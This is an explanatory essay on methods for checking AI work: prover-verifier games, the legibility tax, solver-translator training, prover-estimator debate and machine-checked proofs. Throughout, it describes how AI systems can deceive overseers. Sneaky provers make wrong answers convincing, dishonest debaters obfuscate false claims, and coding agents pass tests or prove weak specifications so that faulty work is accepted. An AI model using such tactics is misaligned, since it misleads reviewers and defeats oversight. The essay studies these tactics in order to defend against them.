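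The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to fool it, and these needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of them fooled it after the first round, though the researchers stopped each attack after 8,000 training steps and tried only a few kinds of attack.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. They were similar when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When it was trained with only a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting deception. Different settings might have fixed either problem.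 But a very strong AI checker may be able to follow unclear work, so training a prover against it may do little to make the work easier for people to read.

The design of the reward mattered too. When the researchers gave correctness priority over being convincing in another version, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which a very small model could tell apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of looking for mistakes. A human reviewer could fall into the same habit if most of the bad code she saw came from one agent with a recognisable style.

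### Human checkers and the legibility tax

A method that helps a small AI model might not help people, so Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. They left out four whose judgments were no better than guessing and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds than on those from earlier ones. They judged solutions from the last rounds as well as the original model's, although the prover had become much better at maths. The researchers were surprised that the benefit carried over from small models to people.

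But the prover was less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone. OpenAI reports that the method achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the legible prover's accuracy at 60 percent and the correctness-only prover's at 80 percent. The 20-percentage-point difference is the legibility tax, the performance lost when a system has to be checkable as well as correct.

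A loss of accuracy that large could cancel much of the benefit. Out of 100 problems, the legible prover gets 40 wrong and the other gets 20 wrong, so a reviewer's false positive rate would have to halve to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same. OpenAI's figure of nearly twice as many errors suggests it would fall by about that much, although the figure also counts rejections of correct work. The reviewer might therefore accept about as many mistakes as before and receive fewer right answers. She would still spend less time on each solution, and she could send the rejected ones back for another attempt.

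The training also makes the model good at deception. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so a developer who releases the helpful one also releases a model trained to write subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot study, ten people caught fewer of the sneaky solutions from later rounds. They had seen the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The researchers suggest using the sneaky solutions to train AI critics. A company could also mix them into the work its reviewers check and measure how many the reviewers catch.

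Known answers seem to be important to the method. Kirchner and colleagues also tried training the prover without roles, rewarding it only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. This is closer to ordinary training on approval. They continued each round until fewer than 20 percent of the prover's answers were correct, then retrained the verifier on the results. The verifier often became harder to fool, but the ten people in the same pilot study did not become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions.

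School maths suits this kind of training unusually well, because each problem has one right answer and the solutions follow a fairly standard form. A developer training a coding agent this way could use hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. But if a faulty program passed the tests, training would reward the agent in the helpful role for making that program convincing.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

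Part of the tax may arise because the prover has to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. A mathematician's rough notes help her find a proof, but she wouldn't give them to a colleague who had to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two jobs, and Kim and Lee tested a way to do it.

The researchers first trained a solver on correctness alone. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each of the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. As in the earlier method, the translator was also trained in a sneaky role, in which it had to make a wrong answer convincing. For that role, the researchers gave it the right answer so that it could avoid giving it.

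| Model | Right answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Its solutions also became shorter and better organised with each round, although length was not part of the reward.

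These results show that the tax can disappear, but they don't yet show that people can check the translations, because Kim and Lee did not ask anyone to judge them. They also trained for only two rounds, with small, old models. The comparison may overstate their method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before it wrote its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of its poor score.

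The translator must also defend the solver's answer when that answer is wrong, which it was on 43 percent of the test problems. A clear translation then helps only if it makes the mistake easier to see.

A mathematical solution can be used without the notes that led to it, but software is harder to separate from the code the agent wrote. If a coding agent writes tangled code and a translator writes a clear description of it, the company will still be running the tangled code. To avoid this, the translator would have to rewrite the code without changing what it does, and someone would have to check that the new program behaves the same way.

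Separating the translator from the solver also lets the developer leave the solver's reasoning alone. This is useful because penalising a model for what a monitor sees in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate is a training method for work that a reviewer may not have time to read in full, such as a 3,000-line code change. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it, and the winner gets the reward.

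*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a code change. One system writes the change, and a second claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on an outside library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company uses a different version of the library from the one documented. A human judge can check which version the company uses without understanding the rest of the change.

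Debate works only if a debater can find the faulty step in an opponent's argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often prevent that by breaking a false claim into many smaller ones. At least one of them must be false, but neither side can tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A debater might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes that neither side can find, as in the earlier example from cryptography. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent has to guess which range to challenge, and the debater divides that range into ten more. They repeat this until the judge checks a final claim, which is almost certainly true.

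The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because an honest argument may also have many steps, and a dishonest opponent could insist that one of them must be wrong. The problem extends beyond number puzzles and arose in Barnes's experiments with people debating physics questions.

The bank in Arora and colleagues' model could cheat its customers because it knew which loans were bad. A dishonest debater doesn't need secret knowledge of this kind. By the same reasoning, an AI system could win approval for faulty code without knowing where the fault was.

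Checking claims at random would be far too slow. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds of debate produce a million final claims. If only one is false, a judge who follows a random path will find it about once in a million debates.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, a prover still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now an estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true instead of finding the flaw. The prover picks one of these estimates and says it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and in the last round a person judges whether the final claim is true. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it got the direction right, and loses them if it got the direction wrong. In earlier rounds, the prover can also gain points by predicting how the estimator's later estimates will contradict the earlier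 ones.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and declares the estimate too low, it has a 90 percent chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. An honest prover whose ten claims were all true would gain 0.1 every time. The estimator can therefore prevent a dishonest prover from gaining points on average by giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty, even though it can't identify the false claim.

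### When an honest argument loses

A dishonest estimator can use the same uncertainty against an honest prover. Suppose that all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true but insists that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. An error of only 10 percentage points on each claim is enough for it to reject a true conclusion with certainty.

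The proof that an honest prover can win therefore requires its argument to be stable. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be no more than

ρ × ε,

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. In the example with ten essential claims, ρ is 10, and it grows with every claim added.

Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are sturdier. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Sturdier arguments also make training more practical. With six rounds, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4⁶, or about 4,000, debates instead of a million.

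The estimator can stop a dishonest prover from winning on average even when an argument isn't stable. Stability is needed only to ensure that honest provers win. The method therefore protects the overseer by rejecting some sound work, like an engineer who refuses every change she can't follow. A coding agent would win by supplying enough reliable tests that the case for its change didn't depend on any one of them. An agent that wrote tangled code would do badly, because the estimator could doubt the code without identifying a fault.

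The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. An honest prover has to know the answer to every smaller claim its argument raises, and the person in the last round has to judge correctly. Each claim must also split into only a few smaller ones, because the proof's limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

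The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could use it in practice, and ordinary training might not find such an estimator. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear whether language models trained this way would behave as the theory predicts.

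Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, because one false step can invalidate the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical claims in a debate and using their method for the other claims.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof states a claim in a formal language and sets out every step, so a program can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. A reviewer has to understand the claim and trust the checking program, but she doesn't have to read the proof.

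Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a proof of the theorem in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude's version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No person could review that much text, but a person can still check the statement being proved, which fits on one line.

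Having a program check an AI system's proof is close to the case in Asriyan and colleagues' model where simplifying a product makes its quality perfectly clear, so designers make only good products. The proof doesn't have to be simple. The AI system gains nothing by making it complicated, because complexity doesn't make the checking program more likely to miss errors.

Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding software large numbers of unusual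 inputs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs are 180 million lines long.

Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 of the entry points that fuzz tests use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. A test can try only some of those inputs, so an agent can learn to pass the test and still fail elsewhere, as the model trained on two easy tests did. The proofs also apply to the compiled code, which is what the computer runs, so confusing source code can't mislead the checker, though it can still be hard to maintain.

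However, a program can give wrong answers without ever crashing. A function meant to check email addresses could accept everything and still satisfy the property that Claude proved. The guarantee also applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a real computer might behave differently.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this view. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

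An engineer who relies on a proof has to check that the property it proves, called the specification, is the right one. Suppose she asks an agent for a program that sorts a list, and the agent proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification. She also needs a proof that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

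If the agent writes both the program and the specification, it can get bad work accepted by proving too little about the program. It could also write a specification so long that the engineer misreads it, which would move the complexity from the code to the specification. She can reduce this risk by writing the specification herself, or by agreeing a short one before the agent starts. She can also test the specification on programs with known faults, since it is too weak if it accepts them.

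Even a good specification covers only what someone can define precisely. The engineer may also care whether the code will be easy to change next year, or whether a new feature is what customers wanted. Nobody has a formal definition of either, so she has to judge both herself.
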